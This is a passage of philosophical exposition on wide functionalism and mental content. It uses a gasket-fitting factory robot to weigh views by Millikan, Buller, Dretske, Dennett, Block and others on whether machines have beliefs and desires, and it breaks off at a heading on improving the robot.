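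Millikan compares psychology with the study of organs. When biologists describe what a heart or a mating display is for, they describe how it works when it contributes to survival and reproduction as it did for the creature's ancestors. This may seldom happen. Most little fish get eaten by bigger fish, for example, but that is not part of how little fish are supposed to live. Similarly, Millikan holds that one function of belief-forming systems is to form true beliefs, although false ones are frequent and could conceivably be average. A desire, like a blueprint, has the function of bringing about what it models, though it may not do so very often.

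If Millikan is right, human beliefs do have many distal causes, but this doesn't matter to their content. The robot's perfect record and the child's patchy one are facts about frequency, and content depends on something else.

She also argues against laws that hold only "other things being equal", because the things that have to stay equal differ from case to case. Brain cells need oxygen to do long division, while computer chips need electric current. A bat can find a silent mosquito in the dark, but a person can't. A law covering every creature with a given ability would therefore amount to the claim that each one would succeed in the right circumstances, and almost anything can produce almost anything in sufficiently special circumstances.

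In *Historical Kinds*, Millikan extends this to people and robots, arguing that human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be separate sciences even if one functional definition fits all their subjects. She compares the case to jade, a name for two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, that resemble each other for unrelated reasons, so a new discovery about one gives no reason to expect the same of the other. Human beings resemble one another because they have a common ancestry and learn from one another. If a robot's designers copied nothing from people, its fit with the definition of a belief would be a coincidence in this sense, and psychologists could not infer anything further about people from studying it. The robot might still have beliefs, but we would learn much less about human beliefs from them than the shared word suggests.

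Colin McGinn suggested a way to keep laws without a uniform environment. *It Is What You Think* quotes his proposal that the part of content outside the head can be a variable in a general law. One such law might be that, whatever X is, a creature that wants X and believes X to be within reach tends to reach for it. This law covers water on Earth, its substitute on Twin Earth, gaskets and ice-creams. It may well be a good law of action, but it takes for granted what each belief is about, so it can't support premise 1.

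In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Robert Cummins doubts that laws would explain much even if psychologists had plenty of them. His example is the McGurk effect, in which a listener hears a consonant like the one the speaker's mouth appears to be forming. Psychologists have confirmed this effect well, but citing it doesn't explain why anyone hears the wrong consonant, because the effect is just the fact that people do. People can also predict something without being able to explain it. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions.

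Cummins thinks psychology mainly explains capacities, such as the capacity to see depth or to learn a language. Psychologists explain a capacity by breaking it into simpler ones. He illustrates this with an assembly line, which can make a complicated product because each station can perform a simple task and the tasks occur in the right order.

This suggests a more promising reply to premise 3. The child has the capacity to recognise ice-cream even if she is sometimes fooled. Cummins also distinguishes a capacity from its side effects. He imagines two machines that multiply, one by the method children learn at school and the other by repeated addition, so that the second takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. Both have the same capacity, and the extra time is a side effect of how the second machine exercises it. Perhaps the child's mistake about the plastic cone is also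 a side effect of recognising ice-cream by its shape and colour.

But somebody could equally say that she has a capacity to recognise things with the shape and colour of an ice-cream, and that she exercised it perfectly in front of the shop window. Cummins concedes that it can be controversial whether a piece of behaviour exercises a capacity or is only incidental to one. The disjunction problem therefore remains, now as a question about which capacity she has. The robot also has capacities by Cummins's standard, so the move from laws to capacities may allow us to say that people have beliefs and desires, but it doesn't stop us from saying the same of the robot.

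### Buller's chameleon

The simple wide account and the views of Harman and Millikan share the assumption that if surroundings help explain a creature's behaviour, they also help determine what its inner states are. David Buller rejects this assumption for mechanisms that natural selection has produced. His main example, which Millikan often uses, is a mechanism that moves pigment around in a chameleon's skin. The chameleon's colour then matches the background, which makes it nearly invisible, so a predator passes it by. Millikan says that avoiding predators is a function of the mechanism, because nothing else explains why selection favoured it.

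Buller accepts the evolutionary story but divides the functions differently. He thinks the mechanism's function is only to redistribute pigment in response to light at the skin, and that avoiding predators is a function of the resulting colour. In his view, selection favoured the mechanism because the colour hides the animal. He imagines a second population of chameleons with the same anatomy but no predators and very cautious prey, whose colour lets them catch food. He says their mechanism has the same function as the first population's, though their colour change has a different one.

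Buller supports this with a test based on repairs. If a car stalls because of a faulty distributor, a mechanic leaves the carburettor alone, because it is still vaporising petrol. He concludes that a part's function is whatever it still does whenever the larger system has broken down but the part itself needs no repair. If someone covers a patch of the chameleon's skin, the patch turns pale and no longer matches the background. Uncovering the skin fixes this without an operation on the chameleon, so its mechanism was working all along.

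The test gives the factory robot a narrow function. If the foreman fills the feeder with liquorice rings, an engineer will empty the feeder and leave the robot alone. The robot's function is to move the arm when the camera registers a dark ring. On this description, it no longer matters whether the environment is uniform, and one could describe the child's visual system in the same way, so the awkward comparison between robot and child disappears. But the description no longer mentions gaskets or ice-creams, which the beliefs were supposed to be about. Buller explicitly sets aside questions about representation. Egan's similar view, that psychologists can use narrow states to explain abilities described in wide terms, keeps the contents but doesn't derive them from those states.

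The repair test is also open to doubt. If a patient has lost a great deal of blood, the doctor gives a transfusion and leaves the heart alone, since it is still contracting. The test therefore seems to imply that the heart's function is to contract, not to pump blood. Buller might accept this, but most biologists would probably reject the test for that reason. He also limits his conclusion to mechanisms that evolution has fixed in a species, and allows that mechanisms shaped by selection within an individual's brain may always need a wide description. Beliefs about ice-cream presumably depend on learning at least as much as on inheritance.

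Another of Buller's tests is more useful for comparing people with the robot. By this test, a mechanism controls for a later effect only if, before it acts, it checks that the necessary conditions are in place or creates them. A video recorder won't turn its spindle unless it contains a cassette, so it controls for turning the cassette's sprocket. But it will turn the sprocket even if the tape has snapped, so it doesn't control for rewinding the tape. The robot doesn't check whether there is a housing in the clamp. If the clamp were empty, the arm would press the gasket against bare metal. A person who wanted the gasket fitted would notice the empty clamp and fetch a housing.

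By this standard, people do better than the robot at securing a distal result. Buller uses the test to argue for narrow functions, but a wide functionalist could use it to say that a desire is for the result that a creature takes steps to secure. What a creature desires would then depend on its control over an effect rather than on how often the effect occurs. Robots could be made to pass this test too, since a cheap sensor on the clamp would let this one check for a housing.

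### Which wide views survive

The argument defeats the simple wide account if "regularly" refers to how often a state has a certain cause or effect. If it refers to dispositions instead, the account still cannot exclude the plastic cone.

Harman's version avoids the factory robot argument because it depends on how a state functions when nothing goes wrong. Millikan's and Papineau's versions avoid it because they appeal to selected functions. Each of these versions still needs an account of what makes one way of functioning the right one. Block's two-factor view also avoids the argument, provided that its theory of reference relies on more than what usually causes what.

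Some wide views are compatible with the factory robot argument because they make no claim about how states get their content. *Wide Computationalism*, for example, describes computational systems that lie partly outside any individual, so some of the processing happens in the surroundings. A factory could contain such a system whether or not G represents a gasket.

A defender of frequencies could still suggest, more modestly, that states have definite contents only where the surroundings are uniform enough, and that people's surroundings usually are, despite the occasional plastic cone. Having beliefs would be partly a matter of luck in one's environment, which is hard to accept for the child whose street has only the toy shop. But the position is consistent, and whether a state has definite content would then depend on how uniform an environment has to be.

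## How a uniform environment makes a machine's states reliable

The five-step argument credits the factory robot with a belief because gaskets are almost the only things that switch on state G. That is a fact about the factory as much as about the robot, and some invented figures show how much the factory contributes. Suppose that the belt has slots, and that an engineer has measured how often the camera's sensor fires and switches on G. It fires on 99% of gaskets, on 95% of look-alike discs (black washers of the right size, for example) and on 0.1% of empty slots. In the factory, half the slots hold gaskets and half are empty. The engineer then moves the robot to a scrapyard, where 5% of the slots hold gaskets, 45% hold look-alikes and 50% hold nothing. These are the expected numbers for 10,000 slots in each place:

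| In the slot | Factory: slots | Factory: firings | Scrapyard: slots | Scrapyard: firings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gasket | 5,000 | 4,950 | 500 | 495 |
| Look-alike | 0 | 0 | 4,500 | 4,275 |
| Nothing | 5,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,955 | 10,000 | 4,775 |

In the factory, gaskets cause 4,950 of the sensor's 4,955 firings, so the probability that a firing means a gasket is about 0.999. In the scrapyard, gaskets cause only 495 of 4,775 firings, and the probability falls to about 0.104. The sensor is the same in both places, so nobody could discover this difference in reliability by taking the robot apart.

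Look-alikes cause most of the fall in reliability. Adding just one look-alike for every hundred gaskets in the factory would make false firings about ten times as common. The rarity of gaskets in the scrapyard also lowers reliability. Even if the sensor never fired at a look-alike, the probability that a firing there indicated a gasket would be only 0.99, because gaskets are ten times rarer than in the factory and empty slots are just as common.

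In one respect, the robot is more reliable in the scrapyard than in the factory. When the sensor stays silent, the probability that there is no gasket is about 0.990 in the factory and 0.999 in the scrapyard, which has few gaskets to miss. So even in one place, the robot's reliability varies with the state it is in and with what that state is supposed to indicate.

The reliability of natural signs also depends on the environment. In *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, Stegmann imagines footprints that raise the probability of quail in a forest by 94%. If the forest also had many pheasants with indistinguishable feet, the same footprints might raise it by only 54%. Millikan once treated such tracks as local signs. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, she held that they can be signs of quail in one area and of pheasants in the next, and that an animal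 can learn from them if it can keep track of which area it is in.

### What a machine "knows"

Situated automata theory makes this dependence on surroundings exact. The computer scientists Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed it in the 1980s as a way of designing robots. On the usual view at the time, a machine knew a fact if it stored a sentence expressing that fact or could derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, proposed to look instead at how the machine's state relates to the state of its surroundings. The definition in Kaelbling and Rosenschein's *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* amounts to this:

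*A machine in state s knows that p if and only if p holds in every possible situation in which the machine is in s.*

Let W be the set of possible situations and W(s) the set of those in which the machine is in state s. A machine in state s knows that p if p is true in every situation in W(s). Designers choose W by ruling out whatever conflicts with the laws of nature or with the constraints they have in mind. In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990), Rosenschein and Kaelbling describe information as arising directly from this restriction on what is possible.

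Suppose a designer narrows W to a smaller set W′. Every situation in W′ in which the machine is in s was already in W(s), so whatever was true throughout W(s) is still true throughout W′(s). The machine keeps everything it knew and may gain more. If W includes washers on the belt, G cannot amount to knowing that there is a gasket. If the designer removes the washers and the occasional misfire on an empty slot from W, G does amount to knowing this, even though the robot is unchanged. Kaelbling and Rosenschein welcome this effect, noting that the more constrained the rest of the system is, the more a designer can deduce about the world from a given state.

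It also follows that a machine knows every fact that never varies. If p is true throughout W, it is true throughout W(s) for every s. The factory's belt is always pale, so the robot knows that the belt is pale whether G is on or off, and even when the controller is unplugged. By the same reasoning, both the robot and a doorstop know that 17 is a prime number.

This is convenient for an engineer. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a 1994 introduction to their approach, quotes an example in which a programmer tells a compiler that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The compiler then produces a small circuit with an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. The circuit contains no sentence about rain and wet ground, and doesn't need one as long as rain always makes the ground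 wet.

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this an external notion of knowledge. It helps designers reason about the system, but the machine can't answer questions based on what it knows in this sense. The notion also leaves no room for error, because the actual situation is always in W(s) and so whatever the machine knows is true. If a washer turns up on the belt, either washers were possible all along and G never amounted to knowing that there was a gasket, or the designer's list of possible situations was wrong. A theory of belief needs a third option, that the robot falsely believes there is a gasket.

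Requiring truth in every possible situation is also very strict. The sensor rarely misfires on empty slots, but unless the designer excludes these misfires, G doesn't count as knowing that there is a gasket, even in the factory. Rosenschein and a student, Michal Irani, worked on a version with probabilities and met a difficulty that the strict version avoids. Under the strict definition, if one component carries the information that p and another carries the information that q, the pair carries both. Probabilities don't combine this way. A gasket is very likely given that G is on, but very unlikely given that G is on and a scale under the slot reads zero. To deal with this, they had the designer set bounds on the probabilities that hold when only part of the machine's state is known.

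Kaelbling and Rosenschein define goals in the same terms. A machine has the goal that p if it carries the information that p implies a fixed top-level goal, which they call Nirvana. Suppose Nirvana is a sealed pump. In the factory, a gasket in the groove always means a sealed pump, so the robot has the goal of a gasket in the groove. But because this implication always holds there, the robot has the goal in every state, even when the foreman has switched P off. It also has the goal of a gasket in the groove and rain on the roof, since that combination implies a sealed pump too. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that their definition makes even an impossible state of affairs a goal at all times, and say that in practice they are interested only in non-trivial goals. This may not make the definition any less useful for design, but it does make these goals different from ordinary desires,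 since a person can want a gasket in a groove without also wanting rain.

### Dretske's fixed background

Dretske also tied information to what a signal guarantees, but he meant to explain minds with it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, says that a signal carries the information that something is F if it meets two conditions:

- Given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that the thing is F is 1.
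- Given only what the receiver already knows, the probability is less than 1.

The second condition removes the odd result about constant facts. If every slot in the factory held a gasket, the sensor's firing would carry no information about gaskets, because the probability of a gasket would already be 1. In surroundings that were uniform in every way, a signal could carry no information at all. The robot needs a constant link between slot and sensor, but the contents of the slots have to vary.

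Dretske insisted on a probability of 1 because a lower threshold would cause problems. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ring is black and the information that it is rubber, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that it is both, since the probability of both might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost over a chain of signals even if no single step lost it. Any lower threshold also seemed arbitrary to him. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know, before looking, that it is red.

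An obvious objection is that almost nothing has a probability of 1. A voltmeter's spring might weaken, the resistance of its leads might change, or a prankster might interfere. Dretske replies that nobody counts these possibilities when working out what the needle indicates. Engineers treat the spring and the leads as fixed and ask how the needle varies with the voltage. He calls the fixed background "channel conditions" and gives any change in them a probability of 0. Without some such background, he argues, everything would be noise. Similarly, he says, nobody could call a refrigerator empty if air molecules counted as things.

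On this view, the steady lamps and the supply of gaskets might be channel conditions for the robot. If the sensor misfires on empty slots only when a lamp flickers, keeping the lamps steady removes the misfires, and G carries the information that there is a gasket. But G never carries that information if the sensor sometimes misfires without any such cause, however pure the supply is.

Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 seems too demanding to some of his critics. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought it was a mistake, but that the general plan could survive it. Stegmann describes later accounts, by Nicholas Shea and by Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini, on which a signal only has to make something more likely than it would be without the signal to carry information about it. By that standard, a firing carries information about gaskets even in the scrapyard, where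 the probability of a gasket is about 0.104 when the sensor fires and 0.001 when it doesn't. But a firing there also raises the probability of a look-alike from 0.043 to 0.895. The relaxed standard is probably closer to how animals learn from imperfect signs, but it doesn't determine whether the state represents gaskets or look-alikes.

Dretske's stricter standard has a different weakness, because its result depends on what one treats as fixed. In his own example, Jimmy and Johnny are identical twins. If the boy at the door could be Johnny, then seeing him doesn't give anyone the information that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny hardly ever comes home this early. *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* discusses a county with one real barn and nine painted façades. Barney looks at the real barn, but given only what he sees, the probability that it is real is 1 in 10,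 close to the robot's figure in the scrapyard. In a county without façades, the same view would have given him the information that the barn was real. The right conclusion is much less clear if the façades are all in the next county, or if a film crew will put them up tomorrow.

Dretske admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to be a channel condition. He argues that ordinary claims about knowledge contain the same element, which is a fair defence of his account of knowledge. But he also wanted information to be something objective that existed before minds and from which minds were made. If what counts as fixed depends partly on somebody's purposes, then so does what information there is, and it becomes harder to explain minds in terms of information.

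### A vending machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes a soft-drink machine that is moved to a new environment, which changes what counts as a mistake for it. The machine is built in the United States and contains a device for detecting quarters, which Dennett calls a two-bitser. A quarter puts the device into state Q, and the device accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put it into Q. Quarters and slugs both affect the device according to physical law, so physics provides no reason to call one acceptance correct and the other a mistake. Dennett says that only the shared intentions of the device's designers, builders, owners and users make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

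Someone then takes the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. A quarter-balboa puts the device into the same physical state that a US quarter did, but the US quarter is now the slug, as the quarter-balboa was in the United States. Unlike the robot in the scrapyard, the device may be as useful as ever, since it now reliably detects quarter-balboas instead of US quarters.

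For Dennett, what the state means when the device accepts its first quarter-balboa depends on why the device is in Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, although the device acquires its new function as soon as someone sees that it is useful and puts it to work. Adding a memory would not obviously change this. Dennett imagines that the device has a counter of all the coins it has accepted, which nobody resets for the journey, and asks whether its first acceptance in Panama would then be a mistaken detection of a US quarter.

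Most philosophers would agree with Dennett so far, because they think a vending machine has only the meaning people give it. Dennett says the same about people, which is far more controversial. He imagines that someone takes a man called Jones to a planet whose "schmorses" look exactly like horses, and Jones sees one through a window. Dretske, Jerry Fodor, John Searle and others would insist that there is a fact about whether Jones mistakenly thinks he sees a horse or correctly thinks he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett denies that there is any such deeper fact.

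Dennett is persuasive about the two-bitser, but nobody designed Jones or chose him for a job, so there is no franchise holder whose decision could settle what his state means. Dennett and Millikan both look to natural selection instead, but they disagree about how much it settles. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan accepts that it is often unclear what selection has selected for, but says that the unclarity is local and that most of what creatures represent is determinate "within quite closely defined limits". If she is right, it may be indeterminate whether Jones's thought is about horses or something slightly wider, but it is certainly not about barns.

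### Gaskets, dark discs and things to be pressed

Uniform surroundings make G reliable, but they also leave it unclear what G represents. In the factory, every gasket under the camera is a dark disc (anything flat, round and black, with or without a hole), and every dark disc is a gasket. The robot's job is to press each one into a groove, so each is also a thing to be pressed. G could represent a gasket, a dark disc or a thing to be pressed, and the robot's record fits all three equally well. This ambiguity is about which feature of a single object G represents, unlike the ambiguity between the gasket on the belt and its earlier drop from the feeder.

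Evidence from more shifts would not separate the three descriptions, because every new object would fit all of them. Situated automata theory can't separate them either, because it treats a proposition as a set of situations. If "there is a gasket" and "there is a dark disc" are true in exactly the same possible situations, they are the same proposition, and a machine that knows one knows the other.

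Dretske has a way of separating some of the pieces of information a state might carry. He imagines that all the spheres in some area happen to be plastic. A brain state could carry the information that a thing is spherical but not that it is plastic, provided that the match between the two is an accident and the state depends only on shape. The match between gaskets and dark discs in the factory is also an accident, in the sense that it follows from the manager's orders to a supplier and not from any law. G would come on for a black washer, so by this test it carries the information that there is a dark disc and not that there is a gasket. Here too, though, the answer depends on which conditions are treated as fixed. If the supply of gaskets is one of them, no washer can arrive, and G carries both pieces of information.

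An engineer could try to settle it by putting unusual objects on the belt:

| Object on the belt | What G does | If G represents a gasket | If G represents a dark disc | If G represents a thing to be pressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black washer | Comes on | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| Cracked black gasket | Comes on | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Sound white gasket | Stays off | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |

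These tests show what the robot will do, and they will usually expose the same kind of ambiguity in software agents trained in unvarying settings, but they don't show which responses are mistakes. "Dark disc" gets the best score because it is closest to a description of what the sensor responds to. By that standard, "whatever makes the sensor fire" would score even better, and a state with that content could never be mistaken. A good score can't be the only thing that determines content, since nobody thinks that a child who takes a plastic cone for an ice-cream believes only that something looks like one.

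Even when the range of situations is fixed, a machine's state could still have any of several contents. Dretske notes that a signal carrying the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and that it is a square or a circle. He chooses among these contents by looking at what the state came to carry during a period of learning, but the factory robot never had such a period.

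### Who decides which situations count

For a machine with a designer, the natural answer is that the designer decides. One example is Polly, a mobile robot built by Ian Horswill at MIT, which found its way with images only 64 pixels wide and 48 high. According to *Historic Robots*, it could tell floor from obstacles by assuming that every obstacle rests on the floor and that the floor is evenly lit and has no strong texture. Where those assumptions hold, a patch of the image that doesn't match the floor is an obstacle, but in a building with patterned carpets it may be part of the pattern.

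But designers don't always know which situations they have allowed for. Horswill warns in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* that it can be unclear which properties of its environment a specialised robot depends on, or how. Fagin and colleagues found that small assumptions can have surprising effects. In one of their cases, a robot called Alice sends a greeting to another called Bob. If Bob receives it, he knows that the line between them is up, but if he doesn't, he can't tell whether the line is down or Alice has sent nothing. Alice doesn't know whether the line is up, but she knows how Bob's knowledge depends on it. An earlier proof had ruled out this combination of knowledge and ignorance, but it relied on an unstated assumption that the facts under discussion never affect whether messages arrive. That is usually true of facts about the weather, but not of whether the line is up.

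Another answer is to count only the situations that the machine actually meets. The designer then no longer decides which situations count, but somebody still has to choose a period and a place. If the robot works for a year in the factory and then a day in the scrapyard, its record is excellent over the whole time but terrible for the last day. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Stegmann reports that it was part of the reason Millikan eventually distanced herself from local information. The same problem arises for the child whose street has only a toy shop, since her beliefs about ice-cream may be mostly false on that street but mostly true in the town as a whole.

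A wide functionalist can't justify counting the factory and leaving out the scrapyard by saying that G is the robot's way of representing gaskets. The range of situations was supposed to help explain why G represents gaskets, so that justification would be circular. Appealing to the owner's intentions avoids this circle in the robot's case, because the owner wants gaskets fitted whatever G represents. But those intentions are themselves beliefs and desires, and the content of the owner's beliefs about gaskets needs explaining as much as G's does.

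## Whether reliable input and output are enough for belief and desire

In a factory where nothing goes wrong, state G tracks gaskets almost perfectly, and the owner's intentions may be enough to make it a state about gaskets. That doesn't make G a belief or P a desire. Many devices respond reliably to their surroundings and do what their owners want, but most people would hesitate to say that a smoke alarm, for example, believes anything.

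### Thermostats

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, considered a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). He thought it had no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating was on.

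He admitted he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy, but he also had reasons. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Thermostats measure temperature in many ways, and a description in terms of beliefs fits them all, while a description of the mechanism fits only one design. He thought ascribing beliefs could also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. The real cause was a stuck valve. His question was a sensible way to look for the fault, but asking which thermostat had a wrong reading would have worked just as well.

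Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, regards such talk as metaphor. People say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle explains that tools extend their owners' purposes, so people naturally describe tools in terms that apply to themselves. He understands English well and German badly, but he thinks an adding machine understands nothing. This is a good answer to anyone who argues from the way people talk, but it is less effective against McCarthy, who argued from what the description is useful for. Searle still has to say what a person has that the door lacks. He says a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain, but a functionalist will want to know which powers those are.

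Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, takes a position between these two. He counts as a believer anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in quantity by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This excludes his lectern, because everybody already knew it would stay put without supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Treating a thermostat as an agent is slightly more useful, though Dennett doubts that its states are about temperature. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it can believe that some A is too F.

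Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye to see people shivering, an ear to hear their complaints, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition rules out some of the other jobs it could have done, until nobody can think of anywhere else it would work. At that point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

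By this standard the factory robot is close to the original thermostat, since it would work just as well on a line of liquorice rings. Adding sensors and limbs would not by itself change this, because a robot with ten sensors, each connected to its own lever, would be equivalent to ten separate thermostats. Dennett's improved device is different because its states also serve as premises for further conclusions, so information from one sensor affects how it responds to the others.

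### A machine that looks everything up

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, uses a thought experiment to examine how much a machine's internal workings matter. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour with one party's remarks all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words and nobody can type very many in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The programmers might choose the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

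The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it is about as intelligent as a toaster. If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to someone who seems to play brilliantly against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves in the game against the other.

Block extends the argument from conversation to all behaviour. A creature whose eyes worked like digital cameras could receive only finitely many sequences of images in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. A robot with this list would act as a person would in every situation. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He adds that this isn't chauvinism, because he excludes only one way of producing behaviour and his Martians could still be intelligent.

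Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) point out in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* that nobody could build the machine, because even a short game of chess would need a list with more entries than there are particles in the universe. They still accept the example because it tests a claim about concepts, as Twin Earth does. The example also resembles familiar cases, such as that of someone who can find square roots only by looking them up in a table and doesn't fully understand what a square root is.

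They also explain that the machine, unlike a person, does not develop later thoughts from earlier ones. If a man learns on Monday that his bus has a new route, this changes how he plans his trip to the dentist on Tuesday. In the lookup machine, past events determine only which entry comes next, and the programmers wrote every entry before the conversation began. Similarly, a duck recipe that sends the cook to another page for the sauce determines which page the cook turns to, but not what is on it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that ordinary people know, at least implicitly, that beliefs develop from earlier thoughts. If so, this requirement is already part of the common-sense role of belief, and the machine is a counterexample only to versions of functionalism that ignore everything between input and output.

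Some philosophers resist this conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, traces the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Block had considered one oddity in that behaviour, that the machine shows no knowledge of recent events, and answered that an intelligent castaway wouldn't either. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends the view that only input and output matter to cognition. In his version of the example, a computer full of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. Each row pairs a possible state of the senses with a response and the number of the next sheet to open. If the spreadsheets have the same input-output properties as the brain, a view like Pelczar's implies that they sustain the same beliefs. This is consistent, but it's hard to accept that a device has those beliefs when it never works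 anything out.

### Judging by dispositions

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, also thinks the details of a creature's inner workings don't matter. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever their brain is like. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to recoil at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. The list of dispositions is open-ended, and the pattern must hold across a wide variety of situations.

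His best argument is about what people use the word "belief" for. Suppose two friends share the whole pattern but different machinery produces it in each, and we decide to say that only one of them has beliefs. We would soon need another word for what they have in common, because we rely on it to work out which birthday presents they would like. We would then use the new word as we now use "belief". Curry (2018) also supports this approach in *Beliefs as inner causes*, arguing that there are no objective grounds for thinking that ordinary people conceive of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. If Curry is right, Lewis's appeal to common sense gives less support to hidden inner states than functionalists have supposed.

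Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences in the pattern. For machines that may have none, he suggests the term "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour and the right tendencies to move from one state to another. He imagines a nursing robot that leaves a patient's pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, says the pills should be there, and then searches or calls for help, or at least doesn't offer the patient an empty hand. It would be natural to say the robot thought the pills were in the drawer, and Schwitzgebel expects people will eventually drop the asterisk and just say "belief".

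A robot with Block's list would behave in the same way, so a purely behavioural account implies that it has beliefs. I find Block's verdict more convincing here, but the factory robot fails by either standard. It fails the behavioural one because G disposes it to do exactly one thing. The robot doesn't count the gaskets, set one aside for later or show surprise when one is missing. It also fails a standard based on internal processes, because G leads to no other state that could develop into a train of thought.

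### States that report and command at once

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Millikan calls states like G pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, because they report a fact and direct an action at the same time. When a hen finds food and calls, the call signals where the food is and also brings her chicks to it. The chicks don't have to combine a fact with a goal. Millikan thinks such states are more basic than beliefs and desires. A state that only reports a fact is useless without a goal, and a state that only sets a goal is useless without information about how to reach it, so a creature needs extra machinery to combine them.

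G seems to be a state of this kind, since it registers a gasket and sets off the press. It can be one even though it needs P. When the foreman switches P off, G still comes on but the arm stays still, so the report and the command appear to have separated. But a sleeping chick doesn't come when the hen calls either, and that doesn't make her call a pure report. P never selects one action over another, and the robot would work exactly as before if an engineer replaced P with an ordinary power switch. G and P looked like a belief and a desire because neither moves the arm alone, but a doorbell also needs both its button and its battery to ring.

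### Bennett's condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks what would justify describing a creature in terms of goals when physics or chemistry could explain each of its movements. He answers that the description must unite episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common, which he calls the unity condition. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, one mechanism explains all of this, so there is no need to say that the creature wants food. Another animal runs, climbs, swims or digs for food, and responds to many different smells and sounds. Its movements are alike only in that they would usually bring food, and the situations in which it makes them are alike only in that it can get food or that they resemble situations in which it could.

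The condition is compatible with there being a mechanism behind every movement. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett allows that each episode, taken separately, may have a deeper explanation that doesn't mention goals. Such explanations leave out the pattern across episodes, which lets an observer predict that the animal will go after a rabbit without knowing how it will do so.

Bennett uses the condition to exclude thermostats, and it excludes the factory robot for the same reason. While P is on, a dark ring under the camera always leads to the same movement of the arm. The condition also offers a way to find mistakes. Bennett imagines an animal that snaps at flies and occasionally at windblown bits of bark. If it has several other ways of catching flies and ignores bark everywhere else, there is reason to think it wants flies and is wrong about the bark. If it has no other dealings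 with either, as the robot has none with gaskets, he suggests that perhaps nobody should describe the behaviour in terms of belief and desire at all.

Christian List and Philip Pettit set a lower standard in *Group Agency* (2011). They describe a small wheeled robot on a table with some cylinders. While the cylinders are upright, the robot only looks around. If one falls, the robot rolls over to it and sets it upright. List and Pettit count the robot as a minimal agent because it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. It sometimes knocks a cylinder off the table, but agents can fail when conditions are difficult.

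Bennett might reply that one rule, to approach any cylinder that is lying down and lift it, covers everything this robot does. But if somebody keeps knocking a cylinder over, the robot keeps putting it back, from wherever it happens to be. The gasket robot lacks this persistence. G switches off once the arm has moved, whether or not the gasket is in its groove, so nothing inside the robot registers whether the job is done. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that there are at least two kinds because neither learned associations nor reasons can explain every purposive action. The cylinder robot may have purposes that are too simple for the full vocabulary of belief and desire.

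### Improving the robot

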